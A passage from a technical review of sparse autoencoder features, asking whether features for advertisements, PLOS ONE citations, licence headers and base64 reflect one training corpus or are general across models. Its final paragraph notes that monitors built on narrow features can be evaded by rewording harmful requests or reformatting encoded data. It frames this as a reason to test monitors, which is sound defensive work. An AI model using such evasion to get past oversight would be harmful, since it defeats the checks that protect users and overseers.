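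Their filters also remove many corpus-specific features. They dropped features whose strongest activations fall on line breaks, spaces or punctuation, which would exclude many of the features for a page template. They then kept only pairs that share a top token and match one-to-one. About 20% of pairs usually remained. The Pythia comparison used 30,000 tokens, so a feature as rare as the one for PLOS would hardly have been active even on text from the Pile. OpenWebText probably contains far fewer PLOS citations.

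The amount of dictionary training text also made a large difference. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, only 2 to 4% of pairs passed the filters, compared with 20 to 30% for public SAEs. They attribute this to the public SAEs' much longer training, on about 8 billion tokens in some cases. Two models can therefore appear to share few features only because their dictionaries were undertrained.

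### Crosscoders between model families

Comparing models from different families requires a way to align their tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, grouped each model's tokens into short windows that decode to the same text and paired the activations for each window. This works well for ordinary prose but probably less well for base64, where two tokenizers can split a long random string in different places and share few boundaries.

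One study trained crosscoders on two pairs of models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had modified. The crosscoders' training text was half FineWeb and half chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The models' developers have not published the pretraining corpora.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models lowers the loss more than one that helps with only one of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so a feature in Llama's part can't help reconstruct Qwen. In tests on artificial data, this design found more of the concepts that were exclusive to one model, but it also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

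They checked the results with an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder:

1. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. They used the map to translate a feature's direction into the other model.
3. They turned up the original direction in one model and the translated direction in the other, and had both models write responses.
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical).

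The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity, so a score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over. Features from the reserved parts scored 5 more often than did the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. The exclusive features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

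These differences between models are real, but their cause is unclear because the models differ in pretraining corpus, architecture and later training. A refusal mechanism probably comes from later training. The exclusivity score is also poorly suited to boilerplate features. Any capable model can write the word "Advertisement", so a translated direction could make Qwen write it even if Qwen had no feature for leftover advertising markers. A low score would then reflect a shared vocabulary.

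### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) fits a single dictionary to small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same features. Of these models, only OLMo 2 has a public pretraining corpus.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as features from separate SAEs that Ognev and colleagues matched after training. This supports the idea that separate dictionaries understate how much the models have in common, since each SAE divides up similar information in its own way.

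However, the training itself rewards agreement. Half of the time, all four models vote on which features to use for a piece of text, and the loss includes how well each model's activations can be rebuilt from another model's features. Ognev and colleagues therefore also tested each model choosing features alone. For each feature, they calculated the effective number of models that use it:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

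Here, $n_m$ is the number of tokens on which model $m$ uses the feature. The value ranges from 1, for a feature that only one model uses, to 4, for a feature that all four use equally. It was close to 4 for most features.

A value near 1 would be a sign that a feature may be specific to one model's corpus. A value near 4 is weaker evidence that a feature is general, because the model-specific encoders may have learned to detect something that a separate SAE would not have given its own feature.

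In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) mapped Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2 into a common activation space and reused one SAE across them. They first screened candidate models by testing how often a linear map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% for those they rejected. The result therefore applies to models already known to align well.

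OpenWebText supplied 85% of the text used to fit the common space. "Advertisement" is common in that corpus, so a dictionary for all five models could contain a feature for it because of the text used for fitting. The feature would be weak evidence that the word was also common in each developer's own corpus.

### Recurrence through shared dictionary text

Ordinary SAEs have the same problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports training SAEs on the Pile for both Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a newer and larger model. If both dictionaries had a feature for PLOS abbreviations, the language models might have learned it from different corpora, but both SAEs would have been trained on the Pile's unusually large number of PLOS citations.

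The Pile may partly account for the base64 features that Neuronpedia lists for both Gemma and Llama models, which weakens them as evidence that the feature is general across developers. Some of the dictionaries were trained on Pile text, which may explain why base64 has its own feature in them. Others have dashboards that display Pile text, which may have given people and explaining models enough examples of base64 to label the feature correctly.

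The recurrence of the base64 feature in Gemma and Llama is still some evidence that both models learned it in pretraining. They have their own pretraining corpora, and training an SAE on text from the Pile can't add knowledge to a model whose weights are fixed. But an SAE can also learn simple token patterns from an untrained network. The evidence would be stronger if the feature did more than detect typical base64 tokens, for example by distinguishing encoded text from encoded images, and if it appeared in dictionaries trained without text from the Pile.

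### A controlled change of corpus

A clean test would be to train several language models with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of training tokens on corpora that differ in only one respect. The PLOS feature is a good example because its trigger depends on both a source and a format.

| Corpus | What changes | What a lost PLOS feature would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The original Pile, with new seeds | Nothing in the text | The feature is unstable |
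| The same articles, with citation keys replaced by numbers | Format only | The feature depends on how somebody converted the papers |
| PubMed Central replaced by the same amount of other text | The main source of the papers | The feature depends on that source |

Each corpus needs at least three models, since a single model might lack the feature by chance. The tokenizer must stay fixed because a new one could split "pone" differently. Every SAE should be trained on the same text with the same settings, and that text must include the citations in their original format. Without them, the SAEs for the changed models could not learn the feature, so its absence would not be evidence about the models. The text used for matching must include the citations for the same reason.

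For each feature in an original model, the researcher then compares its matches in the two groups:

$$\Delta_i = \overline{\max_j \rho_{ij}}^{\ \text{same corpus}} - \ \overline{\max_j \rho_{ij}}^{\ \text{changed corpus}}$$

The bars are averages over the models in each group. Suppose the PLOS feature's correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.40 with the changed corpus, while the DNA feature's falls from 0.92 to 0.88 (the changed-corpus numbers are invented). Then $\Delta$ is 0.58 for the PLOS feature and 0.04 for the DNA feature. To judge whether 0.58 is large, the researcher compares it with $\Delta$ for hundreds of features unrelated to the removed text, such as features for German words or film dialogue.

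A small $\Delta$ would not show that the PLOS feature is general. A model that has never seen these citations may still have a feature for the token "pone", and on the test text that feature would be active in nearly the same places. The measure that combines activation with logit weights can distinguish the two features. If the feature in the changed model doesn't help predict the full stop, the two features activate on the same token but have different functions. In a model with many layers, switching each feature off and measuring the effect on the next token would be more reliable than logit weights.

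The experiment is feasible with models this small. Training a 160-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is a few hundred hours on one modern data-centre chip. Nine models would cover the three corpora in the table.

A limited literature search found no study with this design, though one may exist. In the closest study, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) continued training Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds. They trained one line of models on text generated by the previous model in the line, and a second line on fresh samples of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. Both lines used the same number of tokens and the same settings, so they differed only in the source of their text.

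An SAE from before the extra training became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of the models trained on generated text. Fine-tuning the SAE on each new model largely fixed this. In Pythia, however, classifiers limited to a few features remained worse than in the matched line, even though classifiers using all the features recovered. Changing the training text had spread information across more features without removing it. A feature may lack a match in a controlled experiment for the same reason, so researchers should also test whether a combination of features in the changed model predicts the original feature's activation.

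Gupte and colleagues measured how useful the dictionaries were as a whole and did not track individual features. They also started from a model already trained on its original corpus, so quirks from before the split could remain.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also comes close to the missing control. It continues training the same base architecture on OpenWebText in one experiment and on FineWeb in another, and trains SAEs on the corresponding text. But it compares ordinary training with adversarial training within each corpus. Comparing the two ordinarily trained models with each other would be closer to the control, although their SAEs would need to be trained on the same text.

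### Pythia with and without deduplication

The Pythia models provide a natural experiment on repeated documents, because each size has one version trained on the original Pile and one trained on the deduplicated Pile. Both versions were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about one and a half passes through the 207-billion-token deduplicated corpus.

Removing copies therefore changes how often a model sees a document by less than one might expect. A document that occurred $c$ times in the original and once after deduplication has its share of training multiplied by

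$$\frac{1/207}{c/300} \approx \frac{1.45}{c}$$

| Copies in the original Pile | Change in share of training |
|---|---|
| 1 | up 45% |
| 2 | down 28% |
| 3 | down 52% |
| 10 | down 86% |

Comparing models trained on the original and deduplicated Pile is a strong test of the effect of repetition for documents with many copies, but a weak one for papers that the Pile includes twice. Deduplication could even make some licence headers more common. Because it removes copies of whole documents, a header in a code file with no other copies would become 45% more common. A licence feature that is just as strong in the deduplicated model could therefore still depend on repetition.

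A fair comparison requires training new SAEs for both models with identical settings and on the same text. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M don't meet this condition. Those for the original model were trained on the original Pile and those for the deduplicated model on the deduplicated Pile, so a difference between them could come from the language models or from the SAEs. The baseline is the match between two Pythia models trained on the same corpus with different seeds, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

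With only one deduplicated model per size, a single missing feature could be due to chance in training, so comparing groups of features is more reliable. A researcher could sort the original model's features by how many of their activations fall in documents with many exact copies, then check whether features that depend on those documents lose more of their correlation than other features of similar density and complexity. If the same pattern appeared at several model sizes, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

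None of the studies above makes this comparison. It would show how much a feature depends on copies of whole documents, but not whether the feature would also appear in a model trained on another developer's corpus, because both versions of the Pile contain the same sources.

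## Deciding four cases: advertisements, journal names, licences and base64

Without a controlled change of corpus, judging whether a feature is corpus-specific requires a combination of weaker tests. Two of them need only the original model and SAE. Altering the text that triggers a feature shows what the feature responds to, and ablating the feature shows which predictions depend on it.

### Altering the trigger

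A licence header is an exact string, legal boilerplate and formal prose, so ordinary examples can't show which of these a feature responds to. A researcher can find out by replacing the header with passages that have only some of these properties.

| Replacement for the header | If the feature follows the exact string | If it follows legal boilerplate | If it follows formal prose |
|---|---|---|---|
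| The same clauses in another order | Active within each clause | Active | Active |
| The same words without capitals or line breaks | Weaker or off | Active | Active |
| A reworded licence that keeps the legal terms | Off | Active | Active |
| The warranty terms of a washing machine | Off | Active | Active |
| A formal letter of condolence | Off | Off | Active |
| A chatty summary of the licence | Off | Off | Off |

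If the feature is active on the chatty summary, all three descriptions are wrong, and the feature may respond to the licence's meaning. Changes to the text must come at or before the active token, because later text can't affect a feature's activation in these models.

Neuronpedia lists three automatic labels for one feature in Gemma 2 2B: one about software licences and warranties, "Code, paths, or URLs", and "EXPRESS OR IMPLIED". Testing the feature on a disclaimer without the words "EXPRESS OR IMPLIED", source code without a licence, and a novel with those words inserted would help to choose between the labels.

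The unaltered excerpt has to activate the feature too. Tian and colleagues found that many features stopped activating when they cut the examples to ten tokens on either side of the active one. They also found that giving the text-writing model an automatic label made its text less likely to activate the feature. Writing variants from real examples is therefore safer than writing them from a label.

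In a TopK SAE, a feature can switch off because other features now rank above it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples in which a paraphrase moved a feature from 128th place, the last one kept, to 155th or 205th. These features missed the cut-off by only 0.022 and 0.035. Recording a feature's value before the cut-off is applied distinguishes such a near miss from a real loss of response.

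Rewriting can also change more than the researcher intended. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), rewrites aimed at a punctuation feature changed its activation by 1% of the original value on average, and changed other active features by 22%. Rewrites aimed at a feature for full stops were more selective, changing that feature by 35% and other active features by 11%. The result is easier to interpret when the edits are small and the researcher checks the other active features.

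### Trying to refute a label

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used altered text to try to refute feature labels. Earlier researchers had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on other text. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so the features might respond only to those words.

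For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from the Pile. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into 64-token excerpts from the Pile and measured the effect as

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}} - \bar a_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the feature's highest activation in each excerpt and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. They counted 0.2 as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens. The lower figure includes many weak responses: of the 45 features that responded in that case, 16 had only a small effect. Each feature also received its strongest result from several kinds of insertion, which made a small effect easier to find by chance.

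Gemini 3 Pro then tried to find counterexamples for 248 features that had not responded. For each feature, it wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the feature below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the standard for a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down", regardless of what followed.

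A determined search may find counterexamples to almost any label, so the same search should also be run on a feature with a well-supported label, such as the Arabic script feature. The result also doesn't settle whether the models represent reasoning across many features.

For a suspected corpus quirk, the same experiment should give the opposite result. If GPT-2's feature depends on the word "Advertisement", inserting that word between two paragraphs of a novel should activate it, but inserting "Chapter Two" should not. If both activate it, the feature probably depends on short lines between paragraphs, and the label is too narrow.

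Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why an SAE might prefer a fixed cue to varied content. Suppose a passage adds a cue of strength $a$ in one direction, and content of total strength $b$ spread randomly over $m$ other directions. The sparsity penalty takes $\lambda/2$ off the strength in each direction, which removes most of the content if its strength in each is small. The average squared strength of the content that survives is at most

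$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 3$, $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 100$, the cue keeps 2.5 of its 3 units, while the content keeps at most 12% of its squared strength. A dictionary could therefore learn a feature for a fixed licence phrase even if it doesn't learn one for the general idea of granting permission, which people word in many ways.

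### Ablating the feature

To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activations and runs the rest of the model. SAE training uses the activations but not their effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues therefore argued that if a feature's effects on the output make sense, this must be a property of the model and not only of the data. When they ablated the Arabic script feature in one example, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop.

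Ablation can also show how much of a feature's usefulness comes from the suspected quirk. Let $\delta_n$ be the increase in the model's prediction loss at token $n$ when the feature is off, and let $Q$ be the tokens in quirky text. If the total increase is positive, the quirk's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{n\in Q}\delta_n}{\sum_n \delta_n}$$

Suppose the "Advertisement" feature is active on 800 tokens in page templates, where ablating it raises the loss by 0.5 on average, and on 550 other tokens, where ablating it raises the loss by 0.02. The templates' share of the total loss increase is then 400 out of 411, or 97%, although 41% of the tokens that activate the feature are outside the templates. The comparison text must include passages that activate the feature, because ablating a feature that is already off changes nothing.

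The sum should include later tokens as well as the next one, because a feature active on "Advertisement" might help the model predict that the article will resume a line later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) measures effects over a window of ten tokens and compares delayed effects with immediate ones.

Any ablation does some damage, so its effect should be compared with a baseline. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), removing a feature with a clear meaning changed the logit of its most promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, while removing another feature of similar size changed it by only 0.02 to 0.12. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) instead divides the effect on the target by the average effect on everything else, so a ratio near 1 suggests general damage.

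A small effect from ablating a feature doesn't show that the feature is unimportant, because other features may serve the same function. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablating GPT-2 features for particular names lowered the relevant score by an average of 0.67 logits when that name was the answer, with almost no effect elsewhere. But with 15 such features ablated, GPT-2 answered 98% of the prompts correctly.

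The choice of SAE matters too. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that respond to one word and its variants. This lowered the word's own logit more than ablating comparable features did in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models and SAEs. But with the Llama Scope SAEs, the word stayed within twice its former rank for 96 to 98% of features, compared with 27% in the one GPT-2 layer they tested. They measured the logit of the word that activated the feature, which need not be the next word, so the result is better evidence of what the feature carries than of how much it helps prediction.

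Ablation can't separate a corpus-specific feature from a general one by itself, since a model can use either kind.

### What each origin would lead us to expect

The table gives the likely result of each test if a feature has a single origin. "Dashboard text" means the quirk appears only in the displayed examples and the feature responds to something broader. A dash means the test gives little evidence about that origin.

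| Test | Dashboard text | Dictionary training text | One pretraining corpus | Sources shared by many corpora | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read examples from new text with many triggers | Description changes | Same description | Same description | Same description | Same description |
| Merge copied passages | – | Often few distinct passages | Often few | Often few | Usually many |
| Alter the trigger | Active outside its label | – | Often needs the exact format | Often needs the exact wording | Usually tolerates changes |
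| Ablate the feature | Harm extends beyond the label | May do little | Harm mainly on the quirk | Harm mainly on the quirk | Harm across many sources |
| Retrain the SAE with fewer triggers | – | Disappears | Usually returns | Usually returns | Usually returns |
| Count triggers in other corpora | – | – | Rare | Common, mostly copied | Common, in varied passages |
| Compare a model with another corpus, using the same SAE text | – | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
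| Repeat after removing shared sources from pretraining | – | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |

A real feature can have several origins, such as the pretraining corpus and the text used to train the dictionary. The last two tests are the most informative about pretraining, but they also require the most resources.

### The evidence for the four cases

In the next table, "none found" means that a limited search turned up no published result.

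| Test | GPT-2 "Advertisement" | PLOS ONE | Licence chain | Base64 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dashboard text | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Altered triggers | None found | None found | None found | Partial: decoding the strings |
| Ablation | None found | On example passages | On example passages | On example passages |
| New model seed | None found | Correlation of 0.98 | None found | Correlation of 0.85 for the letter feature |
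| SAE trained on other text | None found | Unclear | Related features in Gemma 2B | Related features in Gemma 3 |
| Other developers' models | Advertising as a subject | Similar labels | Similar labels | Similar labels |
| Controlled change of corpus | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Verdict | Follows web-page templates; one corpus or many unclear | Probably shared sources | Shared sources for licence language; chain undecided | General trigger; level of detail undecided |
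| Confidence | Moderate for templates, low for how widely it recurs | Moderate | Moderate for the language, low for the chain | Fairly high for the trigger, low for the detail |

**"Advertisement".** This feature is probably not specific to one SAE. Neuronpedia lists a similar feature, with a density of 0.050%, from a GPT-2 dictionary that Apollo Research trained by another method. That feature promotes "advertisement" more than any other token. In another set of Apollo Research dashboards, a feature active on a line break promotes "ADVERTISEMENT" and "Spons". But the dictionary on Neuronpedia was also trained on OpenWebText, so it can't show whether the feature would appear with different training text.

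Features for advertising as a subject are a poor match for the GPT-2 marker feature. According to Neuronpedia, one in Gemma 2 2B promotes "advertising", "advertisements" and "ads", and a similar one in layer 0 of GPT-2, with a density of 0.009%, promotes "ads", "commercials" and "billboards". The tokens these features promote start with a space, as words in the middle of a sentence do, whereas the "Advertisement" that Neuronpedia lists for the marker feature has no space, which is consistent with the start of a line. It is unknown whether other models have the marker feature, and inserting the word into other text would be a simple first test.

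Models from other developers seem to have features related to PLOS ONE, which counts against a Pile-only origin. Neuronpedia lists a Gemma 2 27B feature labelled "PLoS ONE publication identifiers", with a density of 0.023%, and a Llama 3.1 8B feature whose label mentions "pone", with a density of 0.001%.

The string recurs because PLOS ONE's permanent article identifiers, which appear wherever people cite its papers, contain "journal.pone." followed by a number. The format with an at sign may still be specific to the Pile. Testing "@pone.0082392", "journal.pone.0082392" and an ordinary citation of the same paper would show whether each feature depends on the format.

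The labels are weak evidence that the two features match closely. Gemma's dashboard uses text from the Pile, which has so many PLOS papers that a feature for journal identifiers in general could look like one for PLOS alone. The promoted tokens don't help, because neither feature's list includes the full stop. Shared sources are the best explanation so far, but correlating the two features' activations on the same text would give much better evidence.

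Neuronpedia lists features for licence language in several Gemma models. One, from a Gemma 2B dictionary trained on OpenWebText rather than the Pile, promotes "license" and "Licenses". A Gemma 2 27B feature labelled "warranty or merchantability" promotes "or" most strongly, which fits the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS". A Gemma 3 4B feature promotes "warranties", "liability" and "disclaimer".

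The Gemma 2B feature could also respond to driving licences, and the Gemma 3 4B feature could respond to any disclaimer. They are evidence that features for legal language occur across models, but they don't show that the models complete the warranty phrase through a chain of narrow features. The chain that Bricken and colleagues found could depend on dictionary size, how often the phrase occurred, or the limits of a one-layer model.

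**Base64.** The case for a general trigger is stronger for base64. Gemma 3 27B has a feature labelled "Base64 encoded strings", and Neuronpedia shows its activations on chatbot conversations instead of the Pile. Its SAE was trained on chats and on text resembling Gemma's pretraining data, so this feature provides some of the evidence that the Gemma and Llama features with Pile dashboards lacked. Many unrelated programs also produce base64, so a model can learn what it looks like without seeing copies of the same strings.

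How finely a dictionary divides encoded strings is a separate question. The Gemma 3 feature above, from a dictionary of about 262,000 features, has a density of 0.001%. According to Neuronpedia, a feature in a later layer, from a dictionary of about 65,000, covers "base64 and hex strings" and has a density of 0.069% on the same text. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 features is more fine-grained here, with three features for base64 and another for hexadecimal.

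A feature can therefore have a general trigger but boundaries that depend on a particular tokenizer or corpus. The feature for digits in base64 depends on the tokenizer. The feature for strings that decode to readable text may depend on how much encoded source code the Pile contains, but nobody seems to have tested this. The claim that "the base64 feature is universal" does not distinguish between recognising encoded text and dividing it in a particular way.

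Features with similar labels can also respond to different text. A Gemma 2 27B feature labelled "base64 encoding" promotes "Sixty", "6" and "encoder", according to Neuronpedia. It probably responds to the name "base64" rather than to encoded strings, since "6" can follow "base". Cho and colleagues found Gemma counterparts for 24% of GPT-2's single-token features, but they matched the features only by label similarity. Such matches are useful for choosing candidates, whose activations then need to be compared.

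### What to report beside a feature

A short record lets readers judge how far a finding is likely to carry over. For the PLOS feature it would look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | The Pile |
| Dictionary training text | The Pile |
| Dashboard text | The Pile |
| SAE | 4,096 features, ReLU with a sparsity penalty |
| Density | 0.02% overall; density by source not reported |
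| Distinct documents | Not reported |
| Matches in other models | 0.98 with a new seed on the same corpus; similar labels in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without correlations |
| Altered triggers | Not reported |

Gaps in the record are as useful as the numbers because they show which tests remain. The record should also list the corpus and tokens used to compute each correlation. It should separate "not tested" from "tested, no match found", because only the second is evidence of absence.

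### When a corpus-specific feature matters

A corpus-specific feature belongs in the circuit analysis of any model that uses it, but it is a problem when researchers extend that analysis to other models. Before doing so, they can repeat the analysis on prompts without the template and check whether the remaining circuit still explains the behaviour.

For steering, the risk depends on the purpose. Turning down a licence feature may be a good way to stop a model from reproducing licence headers, even if no other model has that feature, but it is a worse way to control legal reasoning. When Ma and colleagues turned up three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They added twice each feature's maximum activation, which might lower accuracy whatever the feature represents, so a fair test would also use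 weaker steering and unrelated features.

A narrow feature can do the most harm in monitoring, because a monitor has to work on text that its designers haven't seen. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests that is active on only some of them. If the feature depends on wording common in the dictionary training text, a user can avoid activating it by rephrasing the request. Similarly, a monitor for encoded data might miss an encoded image if it relies on the feature for base64 that decodes to readable text. Before using either feature, a developer should measure how often it misses reworded or reformatted inputs, and measure again when the incoming text changes.
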